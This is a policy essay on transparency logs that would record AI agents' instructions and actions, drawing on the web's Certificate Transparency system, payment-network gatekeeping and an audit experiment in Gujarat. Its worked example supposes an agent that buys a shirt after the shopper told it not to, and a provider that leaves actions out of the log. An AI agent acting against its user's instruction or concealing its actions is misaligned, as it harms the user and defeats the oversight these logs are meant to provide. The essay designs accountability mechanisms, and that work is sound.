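Google also plans to reward log operators by inviting organisations that had a usable log before 1 February 2026 to join the launch in early 2027, about six months before other CAs. It may let would-be CAs prove their reliability by running mirrors first. An agent gatekeeper could similarly give a provider access to its network only if the provider mirrored a rival's log.

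An honest mirror makes each certificate it signs publicly visible. But the certificate authority (CA) can pick its mirror, so one dishonest partner would be enough to help it hide a certificate. CAs that mirror one another are competitors, which gives them some reason to report misconduct, but they also share an interest in lenient rules.

Chrome will also accept a smaller kind of certificate that carries no signatures. Google's servers check that other organisations have mirrored the CA's log, then send browsers a list of trusted hashes, and the certificate needs only a proof that it belongs under one of them. This saves more space but makes users more dependent on Google, because the browser can't check the mirrors' signatures itself.

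The most useful idea for agents is to make the log entry part of the permission to act. If an agent needed an inclusion proof for the shopper's instruction before it could pay, a provider that logged nothing would have no proof to show the retailer. The provider could still log a false instruction, but the shopper's phone could search the log for it.

### Who could refuse an unlogged agent?

A browser receives every certificate a website presents, and a website that wants visitors can't bypass browsers. Nobody has such a complete view of agents. An agent that enters a saved card number on an ordinary checkout page can be indistinguishable from the shopper. Any gatekeeper for agents first has to recognise that an agent is acting, and the agents most worth logging may be the ones that don't identify themselves.

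| Candidate | What it could refuse | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment networks | A payment without a receipt for the instruction behind it | Agents that pose as the cardholder, other ways of paying, and everything that isn't a purchase |
| Cloud providers | Hosting for agents that don't log | Agents on private hardware or smaller clouds, and agents that look like ordinary software |
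| App stores | Apps whose agents don't give users receipts | Agents that people reach through a website, or that businesses run on servers |
| Insurers | Cover for harm done by unlogged agents | Companies that go without insurance or can pay their own losses |
| Public buyers | Contracts for agents that don't log | Agents sold only to private customers, and agencies with exemptions |

Payment networks look like the best candidates to decide which logs count for purchases. Visa and Mastercard already require merchants to follow a shared security standard for card data, which they enforce mostly through the merchants' banks. Both also launched programmes in 2025 to help merchants recognise approved shopping agents.

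A network doesn't need a monopoly to change a provider's behaviour. Suppose a provider earns *m* per purchase, and a network that handles a share *s* of purchases refuses those without a receipt. Logging costs the provider *c* per purchase and leads to *r* in extra refunds and penalties, on average, because shoppers now have evidence. If refused purchases are lost entirely, the provider does better by logging when

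*s* × *m* > *c* + *r*.

If the provider earns $1 per purchase, *r* is 5 cents and *c* is negligible, a network with just over 5% of purchases could make logging worthwhile. If half the shoppers used another card instead, the network would need just over 10%.

Payment networks might not want to refuse purchases by agents, because they would lose the fees. That could change if disputes over agents became expensive for the banks that issue their cards or made people afraid to use the cards. Even then, networks would have a reason to ask only for evidence that protects banks. A bank that wanted to reject a shopper's claim could rely on a receipt for the order, but the shopper would need a receipt for her instruction not to buy.

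**Cloud providers** could cover many more kinds of action, including the rejected tenant's application, which involved no payment. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own agents, and each has invested in at least one leading AI developer. They could obstruct a rival's log while accepting a weaker one from a partner. Chan's warning about surveillance also applies, since a cloud provider would have to inspect its customers' software to find unlogged agents.

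**App stores** have an advantage because Apple and Google already judge certificate logs. A store could also require any app that takes instructions for an agent to save a receipt on the user's phone. This would help put the receipt beyond the provider's control, which cryptography can't do. But both companies have their own assistants, so rivals would suspect them of using the rule to keep competitors out.

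**Insurers** want complete records when they set a price, because otherwise they can't tell a careful provider from a careless one. After something goes wrong, a liability insurer has the same reason as the provider to hope that the shopper's evidence is missing, because it pays if she proves that the provider was at fault. Insurers can also put pressure on companies by refusing cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. But refusing cover works mainly on companies whose customers or regulators require insurance.

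**Public buyers** can set logging conditions without a new law. The US government already requires cloud services to go through a security programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies use them for most purposes. A provider that built logging for a government contract might offer it to all its customers, because keeping two versions costs money. However, an agency that buys agents for its own use could quietly exempt them from logging.

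Payment networks are the most plausible place to start, but they would cover only purchases. Public buyers come next, because decisions about benefits or taxes affect people who never chose to deal with an agent. Neither would cover a private landlord's agent. That would probably take a law, or a widely used letting platform that refused unlogged decisions.

The web's experience suggests that companies will start using logs quickly once a gatekeeper requires them. It is weaker evidence that a gatekeeper will do so, because browser makers had little to lose from exposing bad certificate authorities (CAs). Google's CA business was small compared with its interest in a safe web. Most of the potential gatekeepers for AI agents, however, either sell agents or earn money when agents act.

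### How a captured gatekeeper can undo an independent operator

Suppose a nonprofit runs an agent log with ten honest witnesses and enough money to refuse any sponsor. A payment network requires a receipt from an approved log before it accepts an agent's payment. A large provider that wants to stop paying refunds offers the network more business in exchange for easier rules.

The network could remove the nonprofit's log from its list and cite a few hours of downtime. It could also keep that log and approve a second one, run by a company the provider pays, with looser rules about what must be logged. Providers would then move to the second log by choice. Or the network could keep both logs and accept a receipt for the order alone, so nobody would have to log the instruction behind it.

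In each case, witnesses would still sign each checkpoint of the nonprofit's log and its proofs would still verify, but the log wouldn't include the shopper's next instruction. Receipts she already held would still be good evidence if her bank was willing to look at them.

This kind of capture is also hard to prove. An operator that shows two histories leaves conflicting signatures as evidence, but when a gatekeeper drops a log, outsiders can examine only the decision and the stated reason. That reason may be legitimate, since poor availability sometimes justifies removing a log.

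Having several gatekeepers partly protects against capture. Website owners want certificates that work in both Chrome and Safari, so each certificate has to meet both Google's and Apple's rules. If Google were captured and accepted a bad log, CAs would still need enough receipts from logs on Apple's list. Anyone trying to weaken the rules for everyone would therefore have to capture both companies.

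Either Google or Apple can exclude a log on its own. A CA gains little from a log that either company rejects, because the CA would need extra receipts to make up for the rejection. If Google dropped an independent log for a bad reason, Apple could keep it on its own list, but the log would probably lose most of its entries. Mozilla couldn't do much to help, because it takes its list from Google.

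For agents, even the protection against weaker rules would depend on how people pay. A shirt purchase made with a Visa card has to meet Visa's rules but not Mastercard's, so the provider could steer shoppers towards whichever network had weaker rules. Two payment networks would protect the shopper as two browsers do only if they agreed on a minimum standard, or if her bank or the retailer insisted on one.

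## What would a log run by several operators require?

A gatekeeper can drop a bad log only if another log is ready to take its entries, so an agent log is safer with more than one operator. Several operators could share the job in three ways. They could run separate logs, with every entry going to at least two. One operator could run a single log while the others sign its checkpoints and keep copies. Or they could run one ledger together and vote on each new batch of entries.

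### Separate logs

Certificate Transparency (CT) uses separate logs. If one log's operator refuses to record the shopper's instruction, her agent's provider can try another log. If two logs record it and one loses it, the other still has it. An outage at one operator doesn't stop every agent.

This protection depends heavily on who picks the logs. Suppose there are five and each has a 5% chance of being willing to hide an entry. Two logs picked at random would both be willing in 0.25% of cases. But a provider that wanted to hide an entry would look for willing logs, and the chance that at least two of the five are willing is 2.3%, about nine times higher. A random draw would remove this advantage if the provider couldn't influence it. (The draw couldn't depend on the entry's hash, for example, because the provider could keep changing the random value in its commitment until it got the pair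 it wanted.)

Separate logs also make more work for monitors. The IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates points out that a CT monitor has to check every log and typically downloads the same certificate several times. In the discussion of Valsorda's *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026), Kurt Roeckx wrote that he would probably stop processing some of the 2025 logs because he lacked the resources to keep up. An agent log could grow much faster than a certificate log, which would probably make this problem worse.

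### One log with witnesses and mirrors

With one log, a monitor only has to download each entry once. *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, which announced the web's new design, explains that separate logs may hold different certificates, whereas mirrors of one tree are provably consistent with each other. A monitor can therefore fetch an entry from any mirror.

Overlapping quorums of witnesses prevent split views at low cost, but only mirrors keep copies of the entries. A mirror costs more to run and, according to the IETF draft, may take longer to sign. If readers require a mirror's signature, an operator gains nothing by hiding a logged entry, because the mirror won't sign without a copy of it.

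More signatures also make receipts larger. Five witness signatures take up 320 bytes today but would take up 12,100 with the quantum-safe signatures that may replace them. A phone can easily store that, but the total adds up for a bank that handles millions of receipts.

The main weakness is that one organisation still decides what goes in, and if it goes offline, nobody can add anything.

### One shared ledger

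No single operator decides what goes into a shared ledger. In a common design, one operator proposes a batch of entries, the others check it and vote, and the batch becomes final once enough have voted for it. Another operator proposes the next batch and can include the shopper's instruction if the first operator left it out.

Voting follows the same quorum rule as witnessing. With five operators, one of them dishonest, each batch needs four votes, so two operators could block every batch that contained the instruction. The other three would see them doing it.

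Public blockchains let anyone take part, so they can't give each participant one vote, because one person could create thousands of identities. They give more weight to participants who commit more of something expensive, such as computing power for Bitcoin or a deposit of the currency for Ethereum. This is a poor fit for a log meant to hold rich companies to account, because those companies could buy more weight. Ethereum also normally takes around 13 minutes to make a block final, which is too long for an agent waiting to make a payment. A small group of known operators could agree in seconds.

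Currencies need a single agreed order of transactions, because otherwise someone could spend the same coin twice. Most agent records don't conflict in this way. The Agent Record, the draft on the IETF website, doesn't use a shared ledger for its logs, and that seems right for most purposes. An exception is a permission that an agent may use only once. If the agent could use it with both Visa and Mastercard, the two networks would need a shared record of which use came first. Naming one card in the permission is simpler.

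An operator can also publish its log's root on a public blockchain every hour. Readers who look there all see the same root, but the operator can still refuse an entry.

| Abuse or failure | Separate logs | One log with witnesses and mirrors | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider never submits an entry | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| An operator refuses an entry | The submitter can use another log | Left open, unless witnesses also receive a hash of the entry | Another operator can include it, unless enough operators vote against it |
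| Readers see different histories | Left open, unless readers compare checkpoints or the logs have witnesses | Prevented if the quorums overlap enough | Prevented while fewer than a third of the votes are dishonest |
| An operator withholds an entry it has logged | The other log may still serve it | Prevented if readers require a mirror's signature | Other operators have copies |
| An operator shuts down | The other logs continue | New entries stop, but mirrors keep the old ones | The ledger continues if enough voters remain |
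| Who can see the entries before publication | Every log that receives them | The operator and its mirrors | Every operator |

### How much do five operators help?

Suppose five operators each have a 5% chance of being corrupt, and that one being corrupt tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all five are corrupt is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million.

The chance that at least one is corrupt is

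1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

If the shopper's instruction goes to five separate logs, all five operators would have to be corrupt to hide it from someone who reads every log. But if the entries are readable, a single corrupt operator can leak what she wrote. Adding operators therefore makes the instruction harder to hide but more likely to leak. With ten operators, the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to 40%. This is a strong reason to log commitments, which no operator can read.

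Witnesses fall between these extremes. If a log needs signatures from four of its five witnesses, its operator can create a split view only if at least three are corrupt, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. Two witnesses can stop the log by refusing to sign, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is 2.3%.

The figure of 3 in 10 million depends almost entirely on the assumption that nothing could corrupt all five operators together. The table shows how the figure changes if a single event, such as a break-in at a cloud company they share, could do so. Each operator's total risk stays at 5%, and only the portion that comes from the shared event varies.

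| Chance of the shared event | Chance that all five are corrupt | Chance that at least one is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in 10 million | 23% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 5% |

A shared risk of 1% makes it about 32,000 times more likely that all five are corrupt. Adding a sixth or a twentieth operator with the same weakness then hardly helps. The 5% chance that each operator is corrupt is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often log operators become corrupt. But the relationship holds for other figures, so finding shared weaknesses usually helps more than adding operators.

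### What makes two operators independent?

Browsers mostly check for multiple operators by counting names. Chromium's source code stores the name of each log's current operator, along with any previous operators and when they stopped. Google Chrome's two-operator rule counts operators "as recognized by Chrome". Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Two Years On* welcomed Apple's similar rule as "evidence of diversity". A new operator must declare to Google that it is independent, but its name doesn't show who funds it.

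Companies may resist stricter tests that they have to satisfy. When Google dropped an independence requirement from a draft of its rules, a participant in *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update* (2015) welcomed the change because it removed "a key implementation issue".

Two operators are independent if no single outside party or fault could corrupt or stop both. An agent log's operators could be tested for this in six ways.

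| Test | Two operators fail if |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The same company or investor can choose the leaders of both |
| Funding | Both would struggle to continue if the same funder left |
| Jurisdiction | One court or government can give orders to both, or to the company that hosts them |
| Hosting | The same cloud company holds their servers or signing keys |
| Software | Both rely on the same code to check proofs |
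| Staff | The same person can use both signing keys |

The following five imaginary witnesses have different owners and come from four countries, so they would look good on a list.

| Witness | Country | Hosting | Largest funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States | A US cloud company | An agent provider |
| B | United States | Its own servers | A charity |
| C | Germany | The same US cloud company | The same agent provider |
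| D | Japan | The same US cloud company | A bank |
| E | Switzerland | Its own servers | The same agent provider |

If the log needs four signatures, three corrupt witnesses are enough for a split view. The cloud company hosts three witnesses, and the agent provider funds three. A US court has direct authority over witnesses A and B, and can reach C and D through the cloud company. Each of these three outsiders could therefore pressure enough witnesses for a split view.

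The outsiders don't all have the same power. The provider can threaten to withdraw its money but can't sign anything. The cloud company can always switch off the servers. It could also copy a signing key from an ordinary server, though probably not from a separate hardware device that the witness controls. To choose a safe quorum, the log's organisers should count how many witnesses each outsider could control and use the largest count as the number of dishonest witnesses in the quorum rule. Here they would need all five signatures, so any witness could stop the log by going offline.

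Operators of a shared log could depend on the same hosting company, a problem blockchains have already had. In November 2022, the German hosting company Hetzner cut off operators of the Solana blockchain, and about a fifth of the network's voting power went offline at once. The network kept running because it needed only two-thirds of the votes. If Hetzner had hosted more than a third of the voting power, it could have stopped the network, even though the network had well over a thousand operators.

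Shared software can make honest witnesses fail together too. The revised Agent Record on the IETF website reports a bug that let someone forge inclusion and consistency proofs for logs with more than 2³² entries, or about 4.3 billion. An agent log that took a billion entries a day would pass that size on its fifth day. Five honest organisations running the faulty code would all have accepted the same forgery. The project found this bug in its own audit, after two outside reviewers had found other faults within a day. No outside developer has yet written a second implementation from the specification, so users have only one to choose from.

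### Who may submit, and when can a log refuse?

The company running the agent should have to log an instruction before the agent acts on it. Anyone who deals with the agent, including the shopper, the retailer and the payment firm, should also be allowed to submit entries. This right matters most when the company wants to keep something out of the log. Submissions may be false, so each entry should state who sent it and in what role. Submitters would also need a limit on free entries, because otherwise one person could flood the log using a script.

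An operator should be able to refuse an entry only for reasons on a published list:

- The entry has the wrong format or an invalid signature.
- It is an exact duplicate.
- The submitter has exceeded a published limit that is the same for everyone in its class.

"Our servers are busy" shouldn't be on the list, because an outsider can't check it. An overloaded operator should record the time as an outage, and gatekeepers should count it against the log's required availability.

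The operator should sign each refusal and include the entry's hash and the reason, so that the submitter has evidence of the refusal. It should have a short deadline, such as five seconds, to send either a receipt or a refusal. Gathering witness signatures has taken less than a second on a small log, so such a deadline seems achievable, though nobody has tested it at a billion entries a day. If the operator doesn't answer, the submitter can resend the entry's hash through a witness, which then has its own record that the operator didn't answer.

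Witnesses should sign their refusals as well. Under the revised Agent Record, a witness's refusal counts as evidence against the checkpoint it rejected. But refusals are unsigned, so anyone able to write to the place where a witness publishes could forge one and discredit an honest log.

Operators should publish a first report within a day of discovering a missing entry, a conflicting checkpoint or a stolen key, even if they don't yet know the cause. A fuller account could follow within a month. DigiCert's engineers needed several days to understand why entries were missing from its logs in 2025, so operators who had to give the cause on the first day would be guessing.

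### How to remove an operator

Rules for removal have to protect the log from bad operators without letting a majority expel those it finds inconvenient. Suppose seven witnesses sign a log with a quorum of five. Replacing three honest witnesses with allies of a large provider would make a split view possible. The operators should therefore replace no more than one witness at a time, publish the evidence, and let the witness reply before a vote. Agent companies and the people who deal with agents should both have to approve the removal. If a witness's key is stolen, the operators have to suspend that witness at once and hold the vote afterwards.

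A replacement witness shouldn't count towards the quorum on its first day. The revised Agent Record accepts a witness's signature as full confirmation only if the witness has compared the checkpoint with an earlier one. It also recommends that a witness changing keys sign with both the old key and the new one, so that whoever edits the list of witnesses can't quietly replace a witness.

### What happens to the records when an operator quits?

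In January 2026, Valsorda's company shut down part of its Tuscolo certificate log. All the certificates in that part had expired, and Google had measured its availability at 100%. Valsorda announced the plan on 12 January, stopped accepting entries on the 13th and took that part offline on the 19th. The shutdown caused two problems even though the operator was competent and careful.

The Internet Archive was supposed to store a copy, but the log exceeded its limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item. Valsorda didn't want to split the log up, so he shared it through BitTorrent, which works only while someone keeps a copy online. A log that added a billion 32-byte commitments a day would reach the same limit in 34 days.

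Chrome also still listed the log as usable. Ayer pointed out that new monitors could no longer check its contents, and that false alarms would teach people to ignore real ones. Valsorda made the log readable again the same day. DeBlasio then explained that Chrome's policy doesn't allow an operator to shut down a log, or even stop accepting valid entries, while Chrome lists it as usable. He apologised for not having said so earlier.

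Pim van Pelt of IPng Networks suggested a timetable counted from a log's closing date. After 14 days, the operator would stop accepting entries and make an archive. After 28 days, it would end public access, but only if Chrome had retired the log by then. The operator would delete its own copy after 45 days.

An agent log could follow the same steps in the same order but would need far longer. The IETF draft suggests keeping certificate entries for a set time after the certificates expire, such as six months. An agent's records should last until the deadline for disputes has passed, which could be years for medical or financial advice. An operator that wants to quit should give several months' notice, get a final checkpoint signed by a quorum of witnesses, and hand full copies to at least two other organisations. Anyone with that checkpoint can rebuild the root from an archived copy to check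 that nothing has changed. The operator should also pay for the archive in advance, because organisations often quit after running out of money.

### Choosing and paying the checkers

An operator that picks and pays its own auditor can replace an auditor who reports too many problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution to this problem in Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. An audit often cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

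The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system. The others, chosen at random, got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 rupees that factories in the old system reported paying.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
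4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that 93% of factories complied, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were over the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied. A good reputation is therefore not enough reason to trust an auditor, because the same firm can behave differently depending on who pays it.

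Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Capping them reduces the effect to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe the readings were genuine.

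The experiment is strong evidence against letting a log operator choose its auditor. Each company that submits entries could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors by lot, pay them from the fund and repeat some of their work. But the researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each would help alone. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because auditors in the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonus began.

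Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 active firms in the first year and 34 in the second, while Signal's key directory has three auditors, including Signal itself. The Gujarat experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

It is also easier to measure a factory's pollution again than to find out what a shopper told her agent in the past. An outside body could hire mystery shoppers to give agents instructions, keep their own records and check whether the log matched. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The mystery shoppers would have to look like ordinary customers, or providers could behave well only for them.

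The new system didn't persuade more factories to submit audits. About 70% submitted them in both groups, even though the penalties for not submitting included closure. The dirtiest factories probably cleaned up because the regulator reserved its harshest punishments, including cutting off electricity, for them. Better auditors would similarly do little for an agent log unless someone required companies to submit entries and acted on what the auditors found.

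### One purchase from start to finish

A complete design could combine separate logs with shared witnesses. Suppose three organisations in different countries each run a log, and the same seven witnesses sign the checkpoints of all three. Two of the witnesses are also mirrors. A receipt needs signatures from at least five witnesses, including at least one mirror, so any two receipts have at least three witnesses in common.

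1. The shopper asks her agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. A wallet app on her phone, which a company other than the agent's provider makes, shows her what it understood: "shirt, under $30, no purchase". She confirms.
2. The app commits to each part of the instruction separately, signs the result, and sends it to all three logs. Each log adds it, collects the signatures and returns a receipt.
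3. Her phone keeps the instruction, the random values and the receipts, and sends copies to the provider. The agent can start once two receipts have arrived.
4. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The payment network asks for two receipts and for the part of the instruction about buying. This part says "no purchase", so the network declines the payment. The provider can't use an older instruction, because each one names a task and a card and works only once.
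5. Suppose the agent instead enters her saved card number on the shop's website, so that the network can't tell an agent is paying. The shirt arrives and she contests the charge. Her phone sends her bank the instruction, the random values and the receipts, and the bank checks them without contacting any operator.

Requiring any two of the three receipts lets agents keep working when one log fails. If each log is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, at least two are available 99.97% of the time. If the rule required two particular logs, both would be available only 98% of the time.

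The table shows who would have to cooperate to defeat this design. The last column again assumes that each log operator and witness has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others.

| Aim | Who would have to cooperate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the shopper's instruction out of every log | All three log operators, and she would get no receipts | 1 in 8,000 |
| Hide it from a regulator that reads only one log | That log's operator and three witnesses | 1 in 5,000 |
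| Hide it from a regulator that reads all three | All three operators and the same three witnesses | 5 in 10 million |
| Stop agents from getting receipts | Two log operators, any three witnesses, or the two mirrors | 1 in 80 |
| Find out which phone sent the entry | Any one log operator | 1 in 7 |
| Read the instruction | The provider alone, but not the log operators and witnesses, even all together | Depends on the provider |
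| Leave out an action that only the provider saw | The provider alone | Depends on the provider |

Among abuses involving log operators, the design protects least against violations of privacy. Three logs, instead of one, see the phone's network address. The wallet app could send entries through a relay that mixes them with other people's. The relay would see the address and the log would see the entry, so linking the two would require information from both.

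The bank in step 5 could still reach the wrong answer. The receipts prove that the shopper told her agent not to buy the shirt, but she could have bought it herself and blamed the agent. The provider could defend itself if its agent had logged every action, but that log would be convincing only if the provider couldn't leave actions out. A receipt from the retailer would help only if the retailer could tell whether an agent or a person had placed the order.

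The last row of the table matters most for the tenant whose application a landlord's agent rejected. The tenant has no wallet app that sent an instruction, so one company can leave the decision out of all three logs. A letting platform that received the decision could submit its own entry, but if the landlord's agent never replied, nobody else would have anything to log.
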